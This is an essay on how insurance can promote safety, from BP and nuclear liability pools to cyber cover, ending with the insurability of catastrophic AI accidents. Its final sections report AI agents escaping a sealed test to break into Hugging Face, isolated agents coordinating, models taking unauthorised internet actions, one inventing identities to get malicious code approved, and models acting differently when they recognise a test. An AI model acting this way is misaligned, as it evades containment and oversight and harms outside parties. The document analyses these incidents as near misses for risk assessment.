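Doherty and Smith thought it made sense for BP to insure against small losses and bear the largest ones itself. Many insurers competed to cover small losses, and they could handle the claims more cheaply than BP could. Very few could cover a loss of several hundred million dollars, and BP was richer than most of them. BP's engineers also knew more about its refineries and oil platforms than an insurer's did, so BP had little to gain from an insurer's advice on its largest risks.

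In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the oil spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion. Because of BP's strategy, no outside insurer stood to lose a large part of that sum, so none had a strong reason to question how BP was drilling the well.

BP paid these costs and survived, so it was not judgment-proof. On the simplest economic theory, it already had a full incentive to be careful, and insurance could only have weakened that incentive. The accident shows that a company can have a great deal to lose and still take too little care. Its managers may underestimate the risk of a rare disaster, or want to finish a job that is late and over budget. An outsider with money at risk might correct such mistakes.

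An insurer might well have failed to prevent this accident. A $1 billion policy would have covered less than 2% of BP's eventual costs, and the insurer might have known too little about the well to object. Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig, did have outside insurers, and they did not prevent the blowout.

Many large companies keep their own risks through a captive, an insurer they own. Trout lists several advantages: a captive has lower overheads than an ordinary insurer, adds no profit margin for outsiders, can write a policy to suit its parent, demands less information, and can buy reinsurance directly. Companies often use captives to meet legal insurance requirements, such as those for workers' compensation.

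A captive insurer does not create much moral hazard, because its parent company still bears any loss that the captive has not reinsured. But a captive is unlikely to refuse cover to its parent or overrule the parent's managers. If those managers are overconfident, they will probably remain so. A law that lets firms insure through captives therefore subjects them to much less independent scrutiny than one that requires an outside insurer.

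### The conditions that favour real safety work

Insurers put more effort into large policies because an inspection costs about the same whatever the policy is worth. A $50,000 inspection is a small expense for an insurer with $500 million at stake but makes no sense for a policy that pays at most $100,000. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

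An insurer can also improve safety more easily if it has a small number of similar customers. Its engineers can get to know each one and apply what they learn from an accident at one site to the others. Even scholars who doubt the regulation thesis accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

Mutual ownership or a concentrated market makes it harder for rivals to profit from an insurer's research and for customers to avoid its rules. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals. Some of that success may come from choosing safer members, as with the early factory mutuals.

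Strict liability matters most when one insurer covers a whole industry. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a firm's care by comparing it with what other firms do. An insurer with a monopoly could keep its claims down by bringing the worst firms up to the usual standard and discouraging everyone from going further. A new safety device might cost it money by making every customer without one look negligent. Under strict liability, firms are liable whatever precautions they took, so the insurer saves money whenever the device prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

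Finally, the insurer must have enough to lose from a single accident. An insurer that could be ruined by its first large claim has to study the danger in advance, while one with a small coverage limit can wait for claims and adjust its prices afterwards. This incentive requires the insurer to keep a large share of the risk rather than pass nearly all of it to reinsurers.

### Cases that do not fit

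Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry already met most of these conditions. It had a few dozen similar plants, large policies, and a specialised liability pool that sent engineers to inspect the plants. Skeptics reasonably ask why the pool didn't prevent the accident. Its inspections may still have prevented other accidents, but this one shows that favourable conditions are not enough to prevent them all.

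Trout takes the accident as a sign that mutuals do better than shareholder-owned insurers, because the industry's record improved after power companies set up NEIL and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But government regulation became stricter at the same time, so the improvement is weak evidence for either kind of ownership. The pool may have failed simply because it had less at stake than its large policies suggest, since most of the damage from such an accident is to the owner's property.

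Hartford Steam Boiler spent far more on inspection than on claims and very probably made insured boilers safer, although by Trout's conditions it should have done little. It had thousands of customers and shareholders to satisfy, its policies were small, and no single explosion was likely to ruin it. Car insurers have even more customers and smaller policies, yet drivers who agreed to be monitored also became safer.

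These successes suggest another condition for the list, that the insurer can observe the danger cheaply. A boiler inspector could find a corroded plate with a hammer, and a device in a car can record how hard the driver brakes. Boiler owners also wanted the inspections for their own sake, and the drivers had volunteered to be monitored. Directors' insurers have no comparable way to detect a dishonest manager, and their customers do not want them to look. These two obstacles may explain these insurers' failure better than the number of their customers or the size of their policies.

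## Why insurers need loss data, and how they price rare disasters without it

An insurer whose inspector finds a weak boiler still needs to know how often such boilers burst and how much the damage costs before it can set a premium. It normally learns this from past claims. Insurers of reactors, skyscrapers and computer networks have had to cover disasters that had rarely or never happened, and some judged the danger much better than others.

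### What past claims reveal

An insurer uses its claims record to set the average price, to tell safe customers from dangerous ones, and to find out which precautions work.

The average price depends on how often accidents happen, and luck distorts any count of them. If accidents are independent and an insurer should expect *m* of them, the actual number typically differs from *m* by about √*m*. Nine times in ten, the difference is less than 1.645 × √*m*. For that margin to equal 5% of *m*, the insurer needs

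*m* = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

Actuaries have long used a standard of 1,082 expected claims for estimating how often claims occur from the loss record alone. They need more claims to estimate the average cost, because some accidents cost far more than others. High-pressure fire-tube boilers would have produced 1,082 claims in about 386,000 boiler-years, and American insurers gathered 2.7 million years of experience with all boilers and related equipment in only five calendar years. If reactors had a serious accident once in 400 reactor-years, the 95 American reactors would take more than 4,500 years to have 1,082 accidents.

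A single customer's record is much shorter. Its credibility, or weight against the average for similar firms, is

*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *K*)

where *n* is the number of years in the record and *K* is the number of years at which the firm's record and the average count equally. *K* is large when luck explains most of the difference between firms' records. For rare accidents, it is roughly the average accident rate divided by the variance of the firms' true rates.

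Suppose chemical plants have an average accident rate of 5% a year, or one accident in 20 years, and their true rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. *K* is then 80 years. A plant's record of 20 accident-free years gets a weight of 0.2, so the insurer lowers its estimate of the plant's annual risk from 5% to 4%. If accidents were fifty times rarer and the rates varied in the same proportion, *K* would be 4,000 years, and the insurer would give the plant a discount of only half a percent for the same record.

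Testing a precaution also takes a lot of data. Suppose a new valve cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the insurer would have to observe almost 1,600 plant-years with the valve and as many without it. If accidents were a hundred times rarer, it would need about 157,000 of each.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

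A record with no accidents still limits how high the accident rate could plausibly be. If the yearly rate is *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years without an accident is about e^(−*rn*). When *r* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate, since at any higher rate the chance of at least one accident would have been more than 95%.

If six firms operate for five years without a disaster, an insurer has 30 loss-free firm-years of data, which imply an upper bound of one disaster in ten firm-years. The true rate could also be one in 10,000, which would make a clean record almost certain. The insurer has no good way to choose between these rates from the record. For a policy that pays $1 billion, expected claims are $100 million a year at the higher rate and $100,000 at the lower one.

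Waiting lowers the bound only slowly. The insurer would need 30,000 loss-free firm-years to bring it down to one in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same. When firms keep changing their technology, as AI developers do, their older loss records become a poor guide to next year's risk.

### Losses that arrive together

Insurance is cheapest when customers' accidents are independent of one another. Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Environment and Energy*, give the example of underground storage tanks that each have a 1% chance a year of a leak costing $100,000. An insurer that covers 10,000 of them expects 100 leaks and $10 million in claims a year. The total will seldom differ from that by more than $2 million, so a reserve of a few million dollars beyond the expected claims is nearly always enough.

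Now suppose the tanks share a hidden flaw, so that in any given year either all of them leak or none do. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It needs about $990 million beyond its premiums to be sure it can pay. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the price per tank rises from $1,000 to about $8,900, although no tank has become more dangerous. A large insurer can reduce the extra charge by using the same capital to back unrelated risks.

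Averages are also unreliable when a few enormous losses make up much of the total, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. Heal and Kunreuther list the costliest insured catastrophes from 1970 to 2008, in 2008 prices. Before 1992, the largest was a Japanese typhoon that cost insurers $8.9 billion. Hurricane Andrew cost them $24.6 billion in 1992, the attacks of September 2001 cost $36.8 billion, and Hurricane Katrina cost $48.1 billion. Insurers could have learned little from the twenty years of data before Andrew about how large the next loss could be.

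Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the odds. Heal and Kunreuther describe a survey in which 463 actuaries priced cover against a defective product with an average chance of loss of 1 in 1,000. The median price was five times higher when that chance was uncertain than when it was well established, and ten times higher when it was uncertain and the losses would all happen together.

Part of this extra charge makes sense, because an insurer that has underestimated a danger has probably made the same mistake on every policy. But the actuaries were answering a questionnaire, and in a real market a more confident rival might undercut them.

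### Near misses, fault trees and simulated storms

An insurer can estimate the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened by counting near misses, also called precursors. For example, if reactors have had 40 dangerous failures in 1,000 reactor-years, and engineers think each had a 1% chance of ending in a meltdown, the estimate is 0.4 meltdowns per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 2,500 reactor-years.

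This method requires firms to report their failures honestly and engineers to judge how close each one came to disaster. An insurer that raises premiums after every reported near miss would encourage firms to hide them, as some employers hide injuries. The engineers' classifications also affect the estimated risk. Heal and Kunreuther count two core meltdowns among the 104 commercial reactors built and operated in the United States, plus four reactors that closed for more than a year because of failures that could have caused a meltdown. Treating all six as equally serious would exaggerate the risk of a meltdown, while ignoring the four closures would discard most of the evidence.

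Engineers can also draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. They can then estimate the chance of the accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches, which fail often enough for those rates to be measured. To do this, they need to know all the ways the plant can fail and which failures could happen together.

If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, for example, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fire destroys the cables to both, the chance of losing both pumps is about eleven times higher. In 1975 a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several of a reactor's safety systems at once.

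Property insurers use catastrophe models for storms and earthquakes. A typical model simulates thousands of years of storms, estimates the damage to each insured building, and applies the terms of each policy. The insurer can then calculate its average yearly loss and its probable maximum loss, for example the amount it has a 1% chance of exceeding in a year.

A catastrophe model needs a long record of the hazard, knowledge of how buildings respond to it, and a current list of what is insured. It is especially useful for estimating the damage a past storm would do to today's buildings. Hurricane Andrew would have cost twice as much in 2002 as it did in 1992, mainly because people had built more in its path and property had become more valuable. Terrorists and hackers are much harder to simulate because they can study a target's defences and attack somewhere else.

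Insurers can also ask experts, but experts on unprecedented accidents may disagree enormously. Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* reports that the American government asked experts in 1957 how likely a serious accident was at a large reactor in a given year. Some thought the question too uncertain for numbers, while others gave figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Estimates of the property damage from a complete meltdown ranged from about $500,000 to $7 billion. An insurer would need a record of each expert's past forecasts to decide whom to believe, and very rare accidents seldom provide one.

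A scenario estimates what a particular disaster would cost, but not how likely it is. This helps an insurer decide how much cover it can afford to sell, but not what to charge. Trout collects cost estimates for catastrophic cyber attacks that range from $23.8 billion to $1.1 trillion for the United States alone. Much of the gap arises because the smaller figure covers insured losses, while the larger one covers damage to the whole economy over five years.

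### The first nuclear premiums

When American insurers began to cover reactors in 1957, they had only the government's reactors to learn from, and no accident at a major government site had injured a member of the public. Butler called their method largely "flying by the seat of your pants". They looked at how other insurers priced large suspension bridges and ocean liners, which are also very valuable and rarely destroyed, but learned nothing conclusive.

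The insurers also looked at what banks charged for promising to lend money on demand, typically 0.25% to 0.5% of the sum per year. At those rates, the $60 million of liability cover then available would have cost $150,000 to $300,000 a year. The insurers' own quotations for that amount ran from $30,500 for the least dangerous facilities to $364,000 for a large power reactor. To compare reactors, they set a price for a hypothetical standard reactor and adjusted it for features such as power and location.

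After eleven years, nuclear insurers still did not know whether the general level of their premiums was too high or too low, McClure reports in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*. Liability claims and expenses had come to only about $112,000 in the first ten years, while the insurers had set aside $12 million of premiums to pay them.

The liability insurers charged a cautious price and later refunded what they did not need, including about 99% of the money they had set aside in 1958. A refund can correct an excessive price even if nobody could estimate the risk accurately in advance. Refunds could not have protected the insurers if they had charged too little, because policyholders did not have to pay more if claims exceeded the fund.

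### What nuclear premiums implied in 1981

A premium contains a hidden estimate of the risk, which an outsider can try to work out. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, did this for four kinds of nuclear insurance. Leaving aside refunds, investment income and similar adjustments, their formula is

*P* = *R* × *F* × (1 − *N*) / *S*

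where *P* is the yearly chance of a very large claim, *R* is the premium, *N* is the share of the premium spent on expenses, *F* is the share of claims money that goes to very large claims, and *S* is the size of such a claim.

One mutual insurer, for instance, charged $1.38 million a year for $375 million of property cover. Chernick and colleagues assumed that 15% of the premium covered expenses and that three-quarters of the rest would pay claims for the full $375 million. Those figures imply one such claim every 426 reactor-years.

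| Insurance in 1981 | Yearly premium per reactor | Size of a very large claim | Implied frequency, in reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability pool | $380,000 on average | $73–93 million | 1 in 277 to 1 in 353 |
| Property pool | $1.0–1.75 million | $300 million | 1 in 327 to 1 in 571 |
| Property mutual | $1.38 million | $375 million | 1 in 426 |
| Mutual covering the cost of replacement power | $1.51 million | $156 million | 1 in 187 |

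Trout summarises the study's result as about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which relied on fault trees, had estimated the rate of serious core damage at one in 20,000 reactor-years. The insurers therefore seemed to think such accidents were fifty times as likely. Trout also cites a 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study, based on actual events, as showing that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth.

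Part of the gap could come from extra charges in the premium. If insurers had accepted the official figure but multiplied their price by ten, as the surveyed actuaries did for uncertain and correlated losses, their premiums would have implied one accident in 2,000 reactor-years. That would still leave a fivefold gap.

Real insurers probably added much less than that. A single accident in 1980 could have cost the two American pools at most $460 million, and foreign reinsurers would have paid half. Chernick and colleagues put the remaining $230 million at about 4% of a year's profits for the larger insurers they examined. They found no obvious reason for a large risk charge, though they could not rule one out. The liability premiums also included money the pool expected to refund, which inflates the implied risk. But the property pool had no such refund plan, and its premiums imply a similar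 risk.

The timing is a bigger problem for Trout's argument, because insurers charged these premiums after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By early 1981, American reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident, or 416 reactor-years excluding the smallest reactors. An insurer could have arrived at one in 400 from that record alone.

Prices from before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident are a better test because insurers could not have been reacting to it. In McClure's example of a typical power reactor in 1968, the property rate for the nuclear hazard alone was 28.9 cents per $100 of coverage. Combined with the property pool's 1981 figures for expenses and large claims, that rate implies one total loss in about 660 reactor-years.

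Chernick and colleagues mention another early estimate, one in 1,700, which Denenberg derived in 1973 from the price of the last million dollars of liability cover. But the pools never charged less than $1,000 per million for a power reactor, and that minimum, less the 42% Denenberg deducted for expenses, gives one in 1,724. Denenberg's estimate may therefore reflect the pools' minimum charge rather than their opinion of the risk. McClure says the pools wanted a meaningful return on very large policies even if the danger was almost non-existent.

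If the official figure had been right, the chance of at least one serious accident in 517 reactor-years would have been only about 2.6%. The insurers' prices were therefore probably closer to the real risk in the 1960s and 1970s, but they greatly overstated the risk in the decades that followed. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, whereas a rate of one in 400 would have produced about ten. By the 3/*n* rule, the average rate over that period was probably below one in 1,300. It may have been as low as one in 20,000, but showing that would take 60,000 loss-free reactor-years.

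The insurers deserve credit for not relying on the more optimistic experts. But they based their prices on bank fees, rough comparisons and a desire to be paid for large commitments, so they succeeded more by being cautious than by measuring the risk.

### Terrorism before and after September 2001

Before September 2001, most American commercial property policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. Insurers did not change this after a bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 killed six people and cost them $725 million. Two years later, a bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, but the federal government bore the largest losses.

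The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion at the prices of the time. Many then excluded terrorism from their policies or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Most of that increase must reflect how badly insurers had underpriced the risk before, how much capital they had lost, and how uncertain they had become, because the danger itself had not grown 275-fold. Congress agreed that the federal government would share the cost of future attacks.

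Modelling firms now sell estimates of terrorism risk, and there is some evidence that insurers charge more in industries more exposed to terrorism. According to Trout, underwriters regard the models as very uncertain but better than nothing.

### Who was ready for the pandemic

Life insurers came through the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well. They had long studied records of past epidemics, and regulations such as the European Union's Solvency II rules required them to hold capital against a pandemic. The age of the victims may also have helped, because older people tend to have less life insurance.

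Property insurers lost heavily on policies that pay when a business has to close. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Cyber insurers were also surprised by a sharp rise in claims in 2020 and 2021, as criminals exploited people's fear and hurried moves to working from home.

### Cyber insurers' good years

Trout judges cyber insurers mainly by their loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums earned. Insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little, and one below 40% suggests that they charged too much. In 2017, the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and the NotPetya attack about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between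 $400 million and $1.5 billion in 2024, and early reports suggest that it did not raise premiums much. Trout concludes that insurers had allowed for such events in their prices.

The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. By Trout's own standard, 32.4% suggests that cyber insurance was overpriced. The figure also leaves out damage that other kinds of insurance paid for. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies, so insurers that had never meant to cover a cyber attack faced some of the largest claims.

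Trout blames the bad results of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic rather than on a failure to price cyber risk. Loss ratios later returned to their earlier level, which gives this view some support. But premiums had risen steeply in the meantime, which would also have brought the ratio down. If analysts can blame every bad year on an outside cause, the loss ratio is a weak test of how well insurers price cyber risk.

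A run of profitable years is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores the risk still has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one. Cyber policies also exclude many catastrophic losses or pay only a small part of them, so cyber insurers are profitable partly because their customers bear those risks.

### Whether insurers price the dangers they recognise

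Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a danger competently once they have recognised it, even if they are unsure how likely or severe it is, but fail badly when they have not thought of it. Life insurers' experience of the pandemic supports this well, and nuclear insurance supports it to some extent.

Terrorism fits Trout's rule less well. Insurers had paid claims for an attack on the World Trade Center eight years before its destruction, so they knew that terrorists might attack it. Heal and Kunreuther explain that insurers considered a major loss too unlikely to deserve attention. Similarly, a property insurer that tried to exclude pandemics had plainly thought of them. Calling a danger unrecognised because insurers mispriced it makes the rule true almost by definition.

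Trout does not include natural disasters, which are a harder test. Florida's insurers knew about hurricanes, but nine became insolvent after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. California's insurers knew about earthquakes too, but after the Northridge earthquake of 1994 many of them restricted or stopped selling home insurance, because state law required them to offer earthquake cover with it. Recognising a danger is not enough, and insurers do better when they also calculate what it could cost them across all their policies, charge for it explicitly, and hold enough capital to pay.

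Insurance that is priced correctly on average may still do little for safety. Trout accepts that cyber insurers' overall results do not show whether they can tell a well-protected company from a careless one. If they cannot, a company that improves its defences will not get the discount it deserves. An insurer that cannot tell companies apart can still require precautions, as the New England mutuals did with sprinklers. But it can also exclude the danger from its coverage, as many insurers did with terrorism after 2001, and then it has no financial reason to prevent it.

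## Insurance against catastrophic AI accidents

Many insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies, much as they excluded terrorism after 2001. A few specialists sell cover for AI, with limits of up to about $50 million. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems, hold little insurance against the worst accidents they might cause. No such accident has happened yet, so insurers have no claims record for them.

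### What ordinary policies still cover

Most existing business policies do not mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay if an AI system causes a loss of a kind the policy covers, which the industry calls silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that make plans and act on them with little human supervision, as of March 2026. Some people in the industry think warnings about this exposure are overblown and meant to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

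In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how insurers are ending silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many American insurers use, made exclusions available for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in January 2026. More than 60 insurers applied to state regulators to exclude AI, mostly with the Office's wording. By April, regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers.

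Some insurers wrote broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a defendant could lose its insurance just because a lawyer mentioned AI in the lawsuit, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

An insurer with permission to exclude AI might not use it. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, so the number of applications overstates how many customers have lost cover. But Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked theirs. The owner of the Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean.

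### Specialist policies and the developers' own cover

Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer in losses from false or poor output. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in cover. Customers must meet AIUC's own safety standard to be covered, and outside evaluators test their systems every quarter. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy.

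These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI or build products with it. A condition of cover might lead such a business to supervise its AI agents better, but it gives the insurer no direct control over how a developer trains or tests the underlying model.

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Its rival Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and warned investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic also warned in the filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from such an incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

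Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of the risk. But Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short once, when it did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Developers also limit what their customers can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer that paid $100,000 in that period and lost $10 million through a faulty model could recover at most $100,000. The cap would not bind people who never signed the contract, so it offers OpenAI little protection against claims by victims of a large accident.

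Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion accident itself, though it would be judgment-proof for a $1 trillion one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand, although it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A $300 million policy like OpenAI's would equal about 0.2% of the $131 billion. Like BP before the Deepwater Horizon spill, Anthropic already has a great deal to lose. For accidents it could pay for, insurance would make it safer only by correcting some other problem, such as overconfidence or haste to beat a competitor.

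### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products, using public material up to May 2026. Fourteen of the products offer AI cover, six are older kinds of policy, and six are exclusions. Three people separately classified each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, excluded, unclear, or without a public position, and then settled their disagreements.

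The researchers generally counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. The contracts may cover less, so they treat their count as an upper bound.

Insurers have specialised in different AI risks. In their public material, Munich Re emphasises models that become less accurate over time, Armilla emphasises invented output, and the insurer Coalition emphasises faked video and audio. Older policies might or might not cover many other AI losses, and the new exclusions rule out cover for some of them.

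Leung and colleagues also identify three problems that ordinary insurance does not fit. One is that an attacker can plant instructions that make an AI system leak private data, if the system can read that data, takes in material from strangers and can send messages out. The researchers think such systems need better controls before they need insurance. Another is companies lying to investors about their use of AI, which is deliberate wrongdoing of the kind insurers have long refused to cover.

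The researchers regard only the third problem, many customers depending on one model, as new. An insurer may have a law firm, a hospital and a retailer among its customers and expect their losses to be unrelated. If all three use the same model, one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. The insurer may not foresee this, because underwriters seldom collect much information about how their customers use AI.

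A single failure can already hit many businesses at once, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024, so the problem is less new than the researchers suggest. But AI could make it worse because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The researchers advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier for now, so even a policy written for AI may not cover the accident that would hurt the most customers.

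The list of 55 threats comes mainly from catalogues of computer security problems and has only one entry for losses that spread across many clients. The study is therefore more informative about everyday AI failures than about catastrophes.

### Which data are missing

An underwriter asked to cover a frontier AI developer against catastrophe has no past losses of that kind to work from. Existing AI losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Underwriters can't use these losses to estimate how often an AI system might help someone attack a power grid, or what the attack would cost, and data from more refund disputes would not help.

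Insurers also have very few AI developers to observe. A few loss-free years at a handful of firms is consistent with a very wide range of accident rates, and an insurer has almost no way to tell from losses alone which firm is the most careful.

AI systems change faster than insurers can build up a claims record. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start. The increase would be 512-fold over the three years of claims that American workers' compensation insurers use. A system that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, but claims from three years earlier would come from a very different product.

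A single faulty model could also cause losses for many customers at once. If 1,000 customers each claimed $25 million, the total would be $25 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", even if they could absorb a very large loss at one client. To estimate its possible losses, an insurer would need to know which model each customer uses, what they use it for, and what would happen if it failed.

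Nobody knows how large the worst loss could be. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could pay, though with difficulty, for catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They also describe an accident that does about $100 billion of direct damage and then costs the American economy several trillion dollars as insurers withdraw and businesses abandon AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* stresses that this is a scenario and not a forecast.

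| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest policy from Armilla | $25 million |
| Largest policy from AIUC | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Most that private insurers might pay for one catastrophe | Low tens of billions |
| Direct damage in the severe scenario | About $100 billion |
| Anthropic's money on hand | $131 billion |

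Some experts also fear that people could lose control of advanced AI and go extinct as a result. Nobody could insure against that, because no one would be left to pay or receive a claim. Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring against smaller accidents with similar causes might still help prevent it.

### Incident reports and shared data

An insurer with no claims to count could count less serious incidents instead. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also sets a 72-hour limit and takes effect in January 2027.

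An insurer would need access to these reports and to data on how much the developer's systems were used, because ten incidents in a million hours of use imply a much higher risk than ten in a billion. Developers might also hide incidents. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, but reporting an incident honestly could add more than that to the premium on a policy worth billions.

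CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, run by the government's standards agency and modelled on one for aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports of near misses a year to the aviation system, which removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS would let companies report routine AI incidents voluntarily on similar terms, and would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

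Removing names from reports makes reporting safer but limits how an insurer can use them. The insurer could estimate an average risk but could not charge a careless developer more. With so few frontier developers, readers might also guess which one a report described.

Shared data can improve safety even when insurers don't use it to set premiums. Trout and colleagues give the example of the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims against American anaesthetists. Doctors used the records to find better safety measures, which helped reduce deaths and premiums. However, those records covered many similar accidents, and frontier AI may not produce enough similar accidents for this approach to work.

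CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to publish than computer security flaws, because an attacker learns nothing useful from a report that an AI invented a medical code. This holds for many incidents, but an attacker could learn something useful from a report of an agent that escaped from a test by exploiting an unknown flaw. An insurer of catastrophes would most want to study incidents of this second kind.

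### Audits and capability tests

Independent auditors could check a developer's safeguards the way boiler inspectors checked boiler plates. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS says New York also requires outside audits, and objects that neither state licenses the auditors or gives their findings any legal effect.

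CSIS would rather have governments license private verifiers, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which paid for the CSIS study. Connecticut will let up to five verifiers operate in a trial from July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and companies whose systems pass can use the result as evidence if they are sued. A bill in Ohio would go further by creating a presumption that a verified company is not liable for harm of the kind the verifier checked, unless the victim can prove serious misconduct.

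The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Banks did the same before the 2008 financial crisis, shopping among credit rating agencies for a favourable opinion. CSIS replies that the state would license AI verifiers and ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a strict verifier could still lose customers to a lenient one, as happens with the societies that inspect ships.

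An underwriter could also use capability tests, which measure whether a model can, for example, find flaws in software or help someone make a weapon. Trout and colleagues would set prices using performance tests of AI systems as a partial substitute for claims data. Developers can test a new model before releasing it, so the results can be current.

A test may show that a model can break into a computer network, but not how often someone will use it to do so or how much damage would follow. Insurers can also lack access to the models. Anthropic restricted one of its best hacking models to approved users, and CSIS cites a broker's analysis that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

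Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, replayed one dangerous scenario with newer Claude models for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The newer models attacked less often than the earlier one but remarked more often that they were being tested. An insurer could not be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

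### The 2026 break-ins as near misses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test and relied on a sealed environment to contain the agents, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

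Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In one run, a model invented identities to persuade a person to approve software containing malicious code. CSIS reports no substantial harm from any of these cases.

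An underwriter could treat the three cases as near misses, but would first have to decide how to count them. The attack on Hugging Face might be one event or 700. With that attack counted as one event, the total is three near misses if the ten British runs also count as one, or twelve if each run counts separately.

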